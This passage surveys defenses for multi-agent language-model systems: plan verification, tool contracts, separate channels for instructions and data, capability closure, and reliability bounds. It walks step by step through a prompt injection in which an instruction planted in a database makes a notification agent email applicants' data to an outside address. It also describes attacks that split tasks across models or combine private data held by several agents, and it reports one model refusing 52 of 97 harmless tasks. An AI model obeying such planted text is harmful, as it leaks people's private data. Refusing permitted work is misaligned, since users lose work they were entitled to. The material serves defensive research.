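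CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A model selects from a fixed list of rule types, such as "A must come before B", and ordinary code turns its choice into a formula. For 85 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, the derived rules named exactly the right state-changing actions. In 20 other cases with hand-written plans, the derived formulas accepted every correct plan and rejected every incorrect one. None of these experiments measured how often rejected plans were successfully repaired.

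### Tool contracts and guided execution

CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so it can't reason about what a tool returns. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, November 2026) gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results, in the tradition of Hoare and Meyer. A language model drafts these contracts and the policy rules from the organisation's documents, and people check them. For each task, a planning model writes a plan as a graph of states, in which a guard condition controls each step.

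Soteria uses Dafny, an automated program verifier, to check the plan. Let Σ(s) be everything known about the plan's variables at state s. If the plan calls tool a with arguments v behind guard g, Dafny must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P(v)

where P is the tool's precondition. After the call, the tool's postcondition becomes part of what is known.

Suppose the shop's order lookup guarantees a positive price, and the refund tool requires an amount above zero and at most $100. A plan that goes straight from the lookup to the refund fails verification, because the lookup's guarantee allows a price of $120. Adding the guard "price ≤ 100" makes the proof succeed. Dafny also checks that the plan can't get stuck, so the plan needs a step for prices above $100, such as passing the case to a person. Finally, it checks that every complete path obeys the policy rules, including rules about the order of steps and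 about which earlier result a value came from.

Common procedures, such as cancelling a booking, become sub-plans that Soteria verifies once and then treats like tools. In one test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the permitted retries when the planner could use sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 when it couldn't. If a plan still fails after the retries, Soteria uses the version that passed the most checks.

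Unlike CaMeL, Soteria uses a language model to carry out the plan. The model reads the tool results and may depart from the plan. A monitor checks each call against the contracts and policy rules and blocks violations, and the model then uses the plan to decide how to continue. The monitor enforces the rules even if the model departs from the plan, but a hostile email could still cause the model to make a different sequence of permitted calls. Soteria therefore doesn't provide control-flow integrity in this mode. A stricter mode allows only the calls in the plan, though the planner writes a new plan at each turn of a conversation.

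He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. The tasks were 50 airline and 114 retail conversations from τ²-bench, and 43 of the 108 tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with many tool calls. The researchers chose the Toolathlon tasks that involve files, documents and terminals. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, in percentages of tasks, were:

| Condition | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
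|---|---|---|---|
| No guard, completed | 64.0 | 53.5 | 30.2 |
| No guard, completed without a violation | 52.0 | 46.5 | 11.6 |
| Best of three other guards, completed without a violation | 56.0 | 38.6 | 9.3 |
| Soteria, completed without a violation | 88.0 | 90.4 | 18.6 |

The retail gain is surprisingly large for a safety system, and it comes mostly from the plan. Without a plan, Opus often looked up everything it needed and then passed the customer to a human. Of the tasks that required an action, Opus took it in only 57% when working alone and in all of them under Soteria. On Toolathlon, however, Soteria completed fewer tasks than Opus alone if violations are ignored. Some of those violations were minor, such as not rereading a file after writing it.

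Soteria had no violations with any model on any benchmark. However, the evaluation counted violations of the same 98 rules that the monitor enforces, and the researchers corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results. The absence of violations therefore shows that the monitor works as designed, but not that the rules capture the airline's or the shop's policies.

Verifying the plan accounted for only a small part of the improvement in compliance. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 74% of runs had no violations when the model followed an unverified plan. Verification raised this to 80%, adding sub-plans made no difference, and adding the monitor raised it to 100%. In five repeated runs with fewer planning retries, Soteria completed 50.8% of the tasks without a violation (95% interval 46.3% to 55.3%), compared with 48.0% (45.5% to 50.5%) for AgentSpec, so its advantage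 with this model is uncertain. Planning also made airline tasks with Opus more expensive, at $0.80 each under Soteria compared with $0.32 without a guard, but Toolathlon tasks, which need only one plan, became cheaper.

### Facts that only the run can supply

A verified plan can require a check whose result isn't known until the plan runs. In CaMeLoT's security tests, the rule "human approval before strong action" requires only that the plan call the approval tool first. The researchers' example of a safe plan requests approval and then disconnects the computer without checking the reply. The computer therefore goes offline even if the person refuses, unless the approval tool itself stops the plan.

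| Fact | Before execution | During execution |
|---|---|---|
| An approval request comes before the refund | The plan's structure settles it | Needs checking if a model can leave the plan |
| Staff granted the approval | A verifier can check that the plan tests the reply | The reply itself |
| The refund is at most $100 | Soteria can prove that the plan tests the price | The actual price |
| The recipient may read the email's contents | Usually unknown | CaMeL checks the labels |
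| The refund tool keeps its contract | Soteria assumes it | Soteria compares the result with the postcondition |

The last check, like ContrAgent's checks on tool results, runs too late to stop a wrong payment. Checks during the run can also break a liveness property that held for the plan. Suppose nuXmv has verified that the plan sends a confirmation email after every refund. If CaMeL blocks the email after the refund has gone out, because the recipient isn't allowed to read part of it, the customer gets the money but no confirmation.

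## Why safe agents can form an unsafe system

CaMeL protects an agent only if the agent's instructions are trustworthy, and in a multi-agent system most instructions come from other agents. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of CaMeL agents can lack control-flow integrity even when each agent has it.

### How data becomes an instruction

The study covers systems in which agents call other agents as tools, forming a tree. The user talks only to the agent at the top, and every other agent treats its caller as its user. The shop could work this way, with the orchestrator calling the database agent and the messaging agent.

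The demonstration used three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2: an orchestrator, an SQL agent that queries a database, and a notification agent that sends emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address. The attack then worked as follows:

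1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote its program before any data arrived. The program asks the SQL agent for the applicants, has the quarantined model summarise them, and tells the notification agent to send the summary.
2. The SQL agent ran its query. The result contained the planted instruction, but the SQL agent's planning model never read it.
3. The orchestrator's program inserted the summary, which still carried the planted instruction, into the sentence telling the notification agent what to do.
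4. The notification agent's planning model read that whole sentence as its user's request. It wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also the email.

The orchestrator and the SQL agent followed the plans they would have followed without the attack. The notification agent also worked as designed, since it planned from what its user sent. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this failure *boundary laundering*.

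Contracts make it easier to see what went wrong. A CaMeL agent guarantees control-flow integrity on the assumption that its instructions are trusted. That assumption holds when a staff member types the request. But the orchestrator doesn't guarantee where the text in the instructions it sends came from, so the notification agent's assumption is unmet. *DelegateGuard* (2026), a system for limiting what agents can delegate, starts from the same problem. Because data and instructions share one natural-language channel, it treats any agent that has read tool output, memory or a message as adversarial by default.

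Protecting agents individually still stops some attacks. In one known attack, hostile public data makes an SQL agent query a private database. The hostile text reaches that agent as a tool result, so CaMeL keeps it away from the planning model. The attack failed in all five trials, as CaMeL's guarantee implies it should, though five trials is a small sample.

### The proof and its assumption

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the problem is general, given an assumption about what agents can do. The assumption has two parts, and child agents count as tools in both:

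- *Returning results.* For any tool an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call the tool and return the result.
- *Passing results on.* For any two tools an agent has, some instruction makes the agent call one and then call the other with arguments that depend on the first result. The two may be the same tool.

In any tree of at least two agents, an agent A with a tool that returns untrusted results must have a parent or a child.

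If A has a child, there is an instruction that makes A call the tool and then use the result to instruct the child. The child plans from A's instruction to it, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

If A has a parent, the parent can get the tool's result by sending A a certain request. Some instruction makes the parent send that request and then use the answer in a second instruction to A. A's second plan then depends on untrusted data that A itself supplied. In the shop, this could happen if the orchestrator pasted the database agent's summary into a follow-up question to the same agent.

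Either way, the system as a whole lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it. The claim is only that at least one instruction exposes the system, so a shop that always runs the same few harmless plans might never be at risk. The claim also requires "depend" to mean that untrusted text can enter the instruction. A program that uses a tool result to choose between two fixed instructions satisfies the assumption as written, but Peters-Gill and colleagues don't count that choice as a violation.

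The proof's assumption is realistic for agents that accept free text, but a designer can make it false. Suppose the messaging agent accepts only an order number and one of three template names. A hostile order note might still cause the wrong template to go out, but none of its text can reach the messaging agent's planning model. The proof no longer applies, because no instruction can make the orchestrator pass on the note's text as an instruction. However, the messaging agent can no longer write anything the templates don't cover.

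### Separate channels for instructions and data

Peters-Gill and colleagues' repair, multi-CaMeL, keeps free-text instructions but gives data its own channel. For the shop, the orchestrator's call changes from

```
messaging_agent("Send this to the customer: " + summary)
```

to

```
messaging_agent(
    message="Send the summary to the customer.",
    variables={"summary": summary, "customer": order.customer})
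```

The messaging agent's planning model reads the message but not the values of the variables. It writes a program that fetches them at run time and passes them to the email tool. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- The message may not depend on any tool output.
- Every variable keeps its provenance label when it moves to another agent.

The ban on tool output in messages is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The user's request fixes the top agent's plan, including every message in it. Each message fixes the plan of the agent that receives it, and so on down the tree of agents. If every call to an agent is replaced with that agent's plan, the result is a single plan for the whole system that depends only on trusted input. As with a single CaMeL agent, untrusted data can still determine which branch runs.

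Preserving the labels lets CaMeL's policies work across agents, so a policy at the email tool can still block an address that came from a hostile order note. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of label explosion, in which every piece of data ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. This probably becomes more likely as more boundaries preserve labels.

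The current version of the interpreter may fail to enforce the ban in some cases because it can miss influence that runs through a condition. For example, a variable may keep its trusted label even though an untrusted value determined whether the program changed it. The argument also covers only agents arranged in a tree. If the shop's agents exchanged information through a shared notes file, there would be no call at which to separate instructions from data.

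*APPA* (2026) restricts the return path instead. An agent that needs to read something untrusted starts a temporary branch of itself, which can return only results with a fixed structure. But *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found that three of four popular agent frameworks do nothing to confine delegated authority, and the fourth confines it only partially.

### How much the repair helps and costs

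To test the protocol, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo, which divides the tools of the AgentDojo benchmark among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. Pairing each task with each attack goal in its suite gives 949 attacked task instances for each of five models. On average across the models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

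The 0.2% is nine successes in 4,745 runs, all with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. All nine were cases of boundary laundering. In one task, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and the orchestrator copied the text of a hostile page into its instruction to the Slack agent.

These figures are weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. The attack goals come from a benchmark for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents were connected could target the boundary. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without protection, but Peters-Gill and colleagues don't conclude that it is generally immune. The difference between nine successes and none is also small. The proof is better evidence for the repair, as is the fact that all nine successes used the route that the protocol closes. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent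 systems, recommends this kind of comparison. A failure in a multi-agent system may have nothing to do with the interaction, so researchers should check whether it disappears when they remove the interaction.

AssetOpsBench measures the loss in usefulness. In this benchmark, an orchestrator and four specialised agents answer questions about industrial equipment. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, out of the 112 left after the researchers removed 29 that were impossible as written.

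| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 |

Models lost an average of 21.6 points when each agent was protected individually, and another 3.2 when the protocol was added. The two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points from individual protection and 0.85 from the protocol, although Fable 5 lost about as much from individual protection as the average model. With the protocol, GPT-4.1 lost 16.1 points, while Flash-Lite gained 6.3. Flash-Lite's gain may well be noise, because most of the percentages have a margin of error of 7 to 9 points.

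The protocol lowered scores more on MultiAgentDojo's tasks without attacks, by a further 8.7 points on average and 7.2 points for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks.

Most tasks failed because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. Other failures involved a mistake at the boundary between agents, with no attacker. When an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates, and its parent's program continued without detecting the substitution. In the shop, the database agent might return the customer's previous order when it can't find the lamp order. A contract could require the reply to repeat the order number, so that ordinary code could check it against the request.

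### Two harmless agents and one forbidden result

Boundary laundering works by taking over an agent. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes a failure that can occur without a takeover, because the agents' abilities are dangerous only in combination.

A *capability*, in Spera's framework, is something a system can do, such as search for flights. A rule S → T means that a system with every capability in S also gains those in T. The *closure* of a starting set A, written cl(A), is everything the system can eventually reach:

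C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {results of every rule whose preconditions are all in Cᵢ}

The computation stops when a step adds nothing new. The set A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capability.

Spera's central example needs only three capabilities. In the shop, they could be:

- r: read customers' records
- s: send email to any address
- f: send one customer's record to somebody else, which is forbidden

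The only rule is {r, s} → {f}. The database agent has r and the messaging agent has s. Each agent is safe alone, because cl({r}) = {r} and cl({s}) = {s}, and neither contains f. Together they start with C₀ = {r, s}, so the rule applies and gives C₁ = {r, s, f}. The union of two safe sets is not always safe. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single precondition, because one of the agents could then reach alone anything the pair could reach.

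Adding an attacker makes the example more realistic. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Let u stand for reading order notes that strangers can write, and c for letting a stranger choose which records appear in a summary. Two rules, {u, r} → {c} and {c, s} → {f}, now replace the single rule.

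| Starting set | First step adds | Second step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Database agent: u, r | c | Nothing |
| Messaging agent: s | Nothing | Nothing |
| Both: u, r, s | c | f |

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this kind of danger by allowing an agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing something or communicating externally. If the shop applies the rule to each agent separately, the database agent passes with two properties and the messaging agent can pass with one. If the shop applies it to the whole system, the system fails because the agents together have all three.

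The joint check is a single closure computation on the combined capabilities. It takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rule set, so the shop could repeat it whenever it adds a tool. Listing all the smallest dangerous combinations in advance is much harder. Even deciding whether a given set is one of them is coNP-complete, so there is probably no fast method for every case. Missing rules are likely to be the larger problem in practice, since the computation can't find a danger that depends on a rule nobody wrote down.

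Spera found joint dependencies, which are steps that need several others together, in 42.6% of 900 benchmark trajectories (95% interval 39.4% to 45.8%). For example, a travel agent can find the best package only after searching for both flights and hotels. Such dependencies aren't unsafe in themselves, so 42.6% is not the share of trajectories that were dangerous. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in one of the two benchmarks, and Spera has not yet finished a planned replication on two other benchmarks.

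Spera states that the underlying mathematics was already known from logic and from models of concurrent processes, and that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. The contribution is to apply this mathematics to AI agents. A follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), restates the theorem for Datalog, a simple logic language for databases, and adds that any system with joint rules will show the effect. This claim is too strong, because a rule that a flight and a hotel together allow an itinerary creates no danger unless an itinerary leads to something forbidden.

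### What the theorem rules out

Spera concludes that checking components individually and then combining them gives "no formal guarantee of system-level safety". This is correct if the individual checks test only whether a component can cause the harm alone. Such checks rely on the unstated assumption that nothing else in the system supplies what the component lacks. The database agent's test shows only that no record leaks as long as nothing else emails the agent's output to strangers. The messaging agent can send such emails, so the assumption fails, much as in the CaMeL attack.

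A contract can state the assumption and assign somebody to meet it. Let L be the set of runs in which one customer's record reaches somebody else. The shop adds code at two interfaces, with these guarantees:

- G₁: any text derived from a customer's record carries a label naming that customer.
- G₂: an email containing labelled text goes only to the customer named on the label.

If email is the only way out of the system, then

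G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ L = ∅

so no run that satisfies both guarantees contains a leak. G₁ alone allows leaks, because labelled text could still go anywhere. G₂ alone allows them too, because a record without a label could pass. Engineers can check each piece of code separately, but they must then show that the two guarantees together exclude L. The theorem doesn't contradict this. In its terms, the mail gate replaces "send email to any address" with a weaker capability, and the rule that led to the leak no longer applies.

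A contract can fail without any component breaking its guarantee, if an assumption is unmet. This weakens Spera's distinction between the theorem and contract failures, which rests on both components being correct and keeping their guarantees. A better argument for the closure method is that it shows everything a growing set of tools can reach, whereas a contract has to be checked against a particular property. The closure can also be used to identify dangerous combinations, which contracts can then block.

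### Joint approval and joint disclosure

Joint dependencies can also make a system safer. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, consider a $100 reimbursement that nobody has really approved. If the payment tool requires signatures from any two of three approvers, one compromised approver can't authorise it. In general, the number of approvers an attacker must compromise is the size of the smallest group whose signatures suffice:

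κ = min |Q|, over all sufficient groups Q

Getting an unsupported claim approved requires compromising one approver if there is only one, and two if approval takes two out of three. These numbers hold only if the approvers control their credentials independently and honest approvers don't sign unsupported claims.

In tests where the proof of approval was invalid, two of four models requested the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The tool's gate carried out none of these requests, as its design ensures. But the gate can't detect a false claim that has enough valid signatures, so the shop still needs to check facts such as whether the customer paid for the lamp.

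Combined information is harder to control than combined actions. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave several agents separate tables, such as customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. By questioning each agent in turn, an attacker could work out that a named person with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring their own heart, which no single agent's table showed. Across 119 harmful and harmless scenarios, agents whose only defense was to reason step by step before answering blocked as few as 31% of the sensitive queries, depending on the model. The attacker received a correct plan in advance, so these results are closer to a worst case than a typical one.

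When the agents shared their question histories and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90% of the sensitive queries. They completed 66% to 70% of the harmless tasks, compared with roughly 64% to 76% for agents that only reasoned step by step. The shared history gives each agent information that it would lack if it checked queries separately. But the veto still depends on a model's judgement, so it doesn't guarantee that every sensitive query will be blocked.

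Sometimes nobody can check the components together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that an attacker can split a harmful task between models, giving the difficult but harmless parts to a capable, well-behaved model and the easy but malicious parts to a weaker one. If different companies run the two models, neither company sees the whole task, and the models interact only through the attacker.

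## Reliability of a chain of fallible components

Code in a gate can satisfy its contract in every run, but a language model usually does so in only most runs. The shop's database agent, for example, might report the right price in 99% of lookups. Engineers then need to work out the whole system's reliability from that of its parts.

### Contracts that hold with a probability

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a contract for agents that sometimes fail. The contract contains preconditions, hard rules that the agent must never break, soft rules that it may break briefly, and recovery actions for when it breaks a soft rule. In the shop, "no refund without approval" would be a hard rule. Soft rules could require a polite tone or an order number in every email.

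Let S(t) be the share of soft rules that the agent satisfies at step t. An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract over a session of T steps if two statements are true whenever the preconditions hold at the start:

- With probability at least p, every hard rule holds at every step.
- With probability at least p, every time S(t) falls below 1 − δ, it is back to at least 1 − δ by step t + k, or by step T if the session ends sooner.

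Suppose the shop has ten soft rules and sets p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3. The messaging agent may then have one soft rule broken at any time. If it breaks two at once, it has three steps to repair at least one of them, and it fails if the session ends first. The definition counts how many rules are broken but not how badly, so a curt email and an abusive one count the same. Each statement may also fail 5% of the time, so the chance that both hold in the same session could be as low as 90%.

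Long sessions are difficult for such agents. An agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each step, independently, gets through 100 steps without a violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Let q be the chance of compliance at each step and r the chance that a recovery action repairs a violation in time. Bhardwaj shows that the agent repairs every violation in a session with probability at least

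1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r)

With r = 0.95, this gives 0.95 for the same 100 steps. The linear formula is only a lower bound, although Bhardwaj describes the result as turning exponential decay into linear decay. If the steps are independent, the exact probability is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, so it still decays exponentially as steps are added, though much more slowly. The improvement applies only to soft rules, since no recovery action can undo the breach once an unapproved $900 has left the bank.

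In Bhardwaj's tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions, compliance with hard rules ranged from 88% to 100%. Recovery succeeded between 17% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. With a recovery rate of 17%, the formula guarantees only 0.17 instead of 0.95.

### From single components to a chain

A chain succeeds only if every component in it does. Let Eᵢ be the event that component i keeps its contract, and pᵢ its probability. For m components, the chain rule of probability gives

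P(all succeed) = P(E₁) · P(E₂ | E₁) · … · P(Eₘ | E₁ ∩ … ∩ Eₘ₋₁)

The probability that all m components succeed is always the product of each component's probability of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded, but using this rule requires knowing those conditional probabilities. If the components are independent, each conditional probability equals pᵢ, the component's own success probability, and the product is p₁p₂…pₘ. Twenty independent steps at 0.99 each then all succeed with probability 0.818.

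There is also a bound that needs no assumption about dependence. The chance that at least one component fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failing, so

P(all succeed) ≥ max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1))

For the twenty steps, this floor is 0.80, and it can't be raised without more information. If each step fails exactly once in 100 runs and the failures all fall in different runs, only 80 runs succeed. If they all fall in the same run, 99 succeed, which is the ceiling because a chain can't be more reliable than its weakest component.

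| Chain | Floor | Product | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 steps at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |
| 5 agents at 0.95 with 4 handoffs at 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.714 | 0.95 |
| 4 components at 0.75 | 0 | 0.316 | 0.75 |

When components are very reliable, assuming that they fail independently barely changes the lower bound on the chain's reliability. For twenty steps that each succeed with probability 0.999, the chain's reliability is at least 0.9800 without the assumption and 0.9802 with it. For weak components, the bound without independence is useless. Four components with reliability 0.75 have failure probabilities that add up to 1, so at least one component could fail in every run.

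The second row is Bhardwaj's own example. A handoff, the transfer of work from one agent to the next, can also fail, for instance if a summary leaves out the order number. Bhardwaj's theorem multiplies the reliabilities of agents and handoffs and adds their soft deviations. It requires the agents' contracts to fit together, as in the non-probabilistic case. It also assumes that, after an acceptable handoff, the second agent's success doesn't depend on what happened inside the first.

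### Two copies of one model

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this independence assumption and found it badly wrong. Pairs of agents worked on retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, with the first agent handing its work to the second. Ordinary code scored the results. The first agent always ran Mistral Small 24B, while the second ran the same model, a smaller model from the same vendor (Ministral 8B) or a model from another vendor (Gemma 3 12B). Each of the three arrangements had 6,000 missions.

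| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 90.0% | 784 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 73.6% | 131 |
| Different model and vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 79.4% | 107 |

The odds ratio is the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails, divided by its odds of failing when the first succeeds. A ratio of 1 would mean the failures are independent. Two copies of one model both failed on 36.3% of all missions, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures were independent.

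Changing the model clearly reduced the association, here and in two other arrangements of agents. Changing the vendor as well made no consistent difference. The higher overlap with a different vendor in the table is misleading because Ministral 8B, a weaker model, often failed alone, which lowers the overlap without making the failures any less related. The odds ratio is less sensitive to such differences in model strength, and it didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements. Bhardwaj and colleagues had registered the prediction that each step away from sharing would reduce dependence, and they report that it failed.

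Part of the overlap may come from the handoff, since bad work from the first agent makes the second agent's task harder. But agents also failed together in the two arrangements where they never saw each other's work. In one of these, the overlap was about 83% for pairs running the same model.

The vendor result rests on one model per condition, so it is weak evidence about vendors in general. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that models from the same company did make more similar mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. These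 figures measure how often models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They still matter for any system that takes a vote, because a wrong answer shared by several models can win.

The main experiment used mid-sized models with high failure rates, and the size of the effect in the strongest models is unknown. In a smaller test, the first agent was Grok 4.5, which failed on only 33 of 1,901 missions. The second agent, still Mistral Small, failed on all 33 of those and on 80 others.

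### Why correlation hurts a backup but helps a chain

Suppose one model writes the shop's emails and a second copy reviews them. Each fails on 5% of missions, and a bad email goes out only if both fail. Let x be the share of missions on which both fail. At least one fails on 0.10 − x of missions, so an overlap of 90% means

x / (0.10 − x) = 0.90

and x is about 4.7%. Under independence, it would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The shop would expect the reviewer to catch 95% of the writer's failures, but it would catch only about 5%.

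The 90% overlap comes from agents that failed far more than 5% of the time, and overlap often shrinks when failures are rare. Holding the odds ratio at 784 instead of holding the overlap at 90% gives 4.3%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on which of the two is held constant. A greater uncertainty is that the second agent in the experiment did its own task and wasn't looking for the first agent's mistakes, so a reviewer with a good checklist might catch more of them.

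The same correlation makes a chain more reliable. For two components,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + c

P(both fail) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + c

where c is the covariance, which is positive when the components tend to fail together. In the email example, c is about 4.5 percentage points.

| Outcome | Independent | 90% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 90.25% | 94.7% |
| Exactly one fails | 9.5% | 0.5% |
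| Both fail | 0.25% | 4.7% |

When two components tend to succeed or fail together, a chain that needs both becomes more reliable than it would be if they were independent. The same correlation makes a system with a backup less reliable, because the backup is more likely to fail when the main component does. In the same-model experiment, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of missions, well above the 38.1% expected under independence.

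Bhardwaj had warned that multiplying the components' reliabilities gives too optimistic an estimate when agents share a model. The sequel proves that the product instead understates the reliability of a two-part chain whose failures are positively correlated, so its advice never to multiply the reliabilities of such components is too broad. Multiplying failure rates to justify a backup is dangerous because it understates the chance that both components fail.

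The product can still overestimate a chain's reliability if success in one component makes failure in another more likely. For example, if the shop's agents share a token budget, a careful lookup might use so much of it that the messaging agent can't finish the email. In longer chains, the product can be too high even when the successes of every pair of components are positively correlated. It won't be too high if each component's success is positively correlated with the joint success of all the later ones.

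Like other backups, voting is limited by failures that share a cause. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three agents and a voter, with some failures due to a cause that all three agents share. Suppose three models judge whether a photo shows a broken lamp, and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.7% of cases. If a shared cause accounts for two of those five percentage points, the majority is wrong in about 2.3% of cases, and adding more models can't bring that below 2%. The system also can't fail less often than the voter.

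A team with a fixed budget might therefore do better to let one model think for longer. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this with voting across several samples in a simplified model. With enough samples, voting does better if the rate of failures shared by all samples is lower than the error rate one agent would still have after unlimited thinking.

### Certifying a chain from partial tests

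The simplest way to measure a chain's reliability is to run the whole chain many times and count the successes. Bhardwaj and colleagues also offer a method for teams that have tested components alone and in small groups, but never all together. It produces a certificate, here meaning a lower bound on reliability with a stated level of confidence.

Suppose three components each succeed on 60% of missions, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%. With only the individual rates, the guaranteed minimum for all three succeeding together is zero. The pairwise rates raise that minimum. The 60% of missions on which the first component succeeds include the 46.5% on which the second also succeeds and the 46.5% on which the third also succeeds. These two groups must overlap on at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of missions, so all three components succeed together at least that often.

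For larger groups, a linear program does this calculation. Four components have 16 possible patterns of success and failure, each with an unknown probability. The program finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, among all assignments of these probabilities that fit the measurements. Because the measurements are uncertain, it allows each rate to vary within a confidence interval. The intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, they all contain the true rates. When they do, the true assignment is among those that fit, so the result can't be higher than the chain's real reliability.

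Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this method to four copies of one model on 717 missions. Using the success rates of individual agents and pairs, the certified floor on the rate at which all four succeed was 0.2455. Adding the rates for groups of three raised it to 0.4116. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of missions, and a direct count would have supported a floor of about 0.50, so partial measurements are a poor substitute for full runs when full runs are available. The method also scales badly because each extra component doubles the number of patterns of success and failure, which exceeds a million with twenty components.

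A team might instead fit a standard statistical model of how failures depend on each other. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a three-component case where such a model matches every individual and pairwise rate but estimates the chance that all three succeed at 0.392, when the true value is 0.330. The model's nominal 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions and 1% of trials with 2,000. More data made the bound worse because it narrowed the interval around the wrong number. The linear program's lower bound was correct in every trial.

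### A certificate that allows continuous checking

Ordinary confidence bounds assume that the team fixes the number of missions in advance. A team that checks the results after every mission and stops when they look good has many chances to stop on a lucky result. Bhardwaj and colleagues avoid this problem with a method based on betting.

Suppose the shop wants evidence that its system succeeds more than 80% of the time. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Let y be 1 if a mission succeeds and 0 if it fails. After each mission, the shop multiplies the stake by

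1 + λ(y − 0.8)

where λ sets the size of the bet. With λ = 0.625, a success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and a failure halves it. The shop issues the certificate once the stake reaches 20. If the chance of success is never above 80%, whatever happened on earlier missions, the stake can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, however often the shop checks. A run of 26 successes is enough to reach 20, and each failure cancels about six successes.

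For each of the six bet sizes tested, at most 4.71% of 8,000 simulated histories with a true success rate of exactly 80% produced a false certificate. A badly chosen bet delays the certificate but doesn't make it invalid. The method uses only the outcome of the whole system, so it needs no assumption about how the components' failures are related.

Once issued, the certificate stays in force, even after 340 consecutive failures in one test of the software. This is mathematically correct but easy to misread, because the certificate is evidence that the success rate was above 80% at some point, not that it still is. After a model update, the shop should start again with a stake of 1.

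### The case for three separate layers

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that no single check can make an agent safe, however reliable the check is. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water if needed, and leave residents alone during rest periods. Three layers check its work:

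- The *user layer* checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours.
- The *operational layer* checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot has been certified. If a clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, it blocks that visit.
- The *functional layer* controls movement. If a resident steps into the corridor, it stops the robot.

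Each layer's guarantee provides the next layer's assumption, and each guarantee holds with some probability.

The argument for three layers depends on when information becomes available. Runs with the same plan can face different conditions in Room 15, so checking the plan alone can't establish whether the visit is safe. Even when the plan and starting conditions are the same, the movements can differ, so no check before the robot moves can rule out a collision. The plan must still be approved before then, because physical actions are often irreversible. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that a design with fewer than three stages must either miss one kind of danger or hide the three stages inside one component.

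This shows that a robot needs checks at three different times, but not that the checks must be separate components. The reason to separate them is that auditors can then measure each layer's reliability. The third layer fits robots much better than software. A refund is a single payment, and nothing in the shop clearly corresponds to steering around a resident. The claim that all deployed language-model agents need these three layers is therefore too strong.

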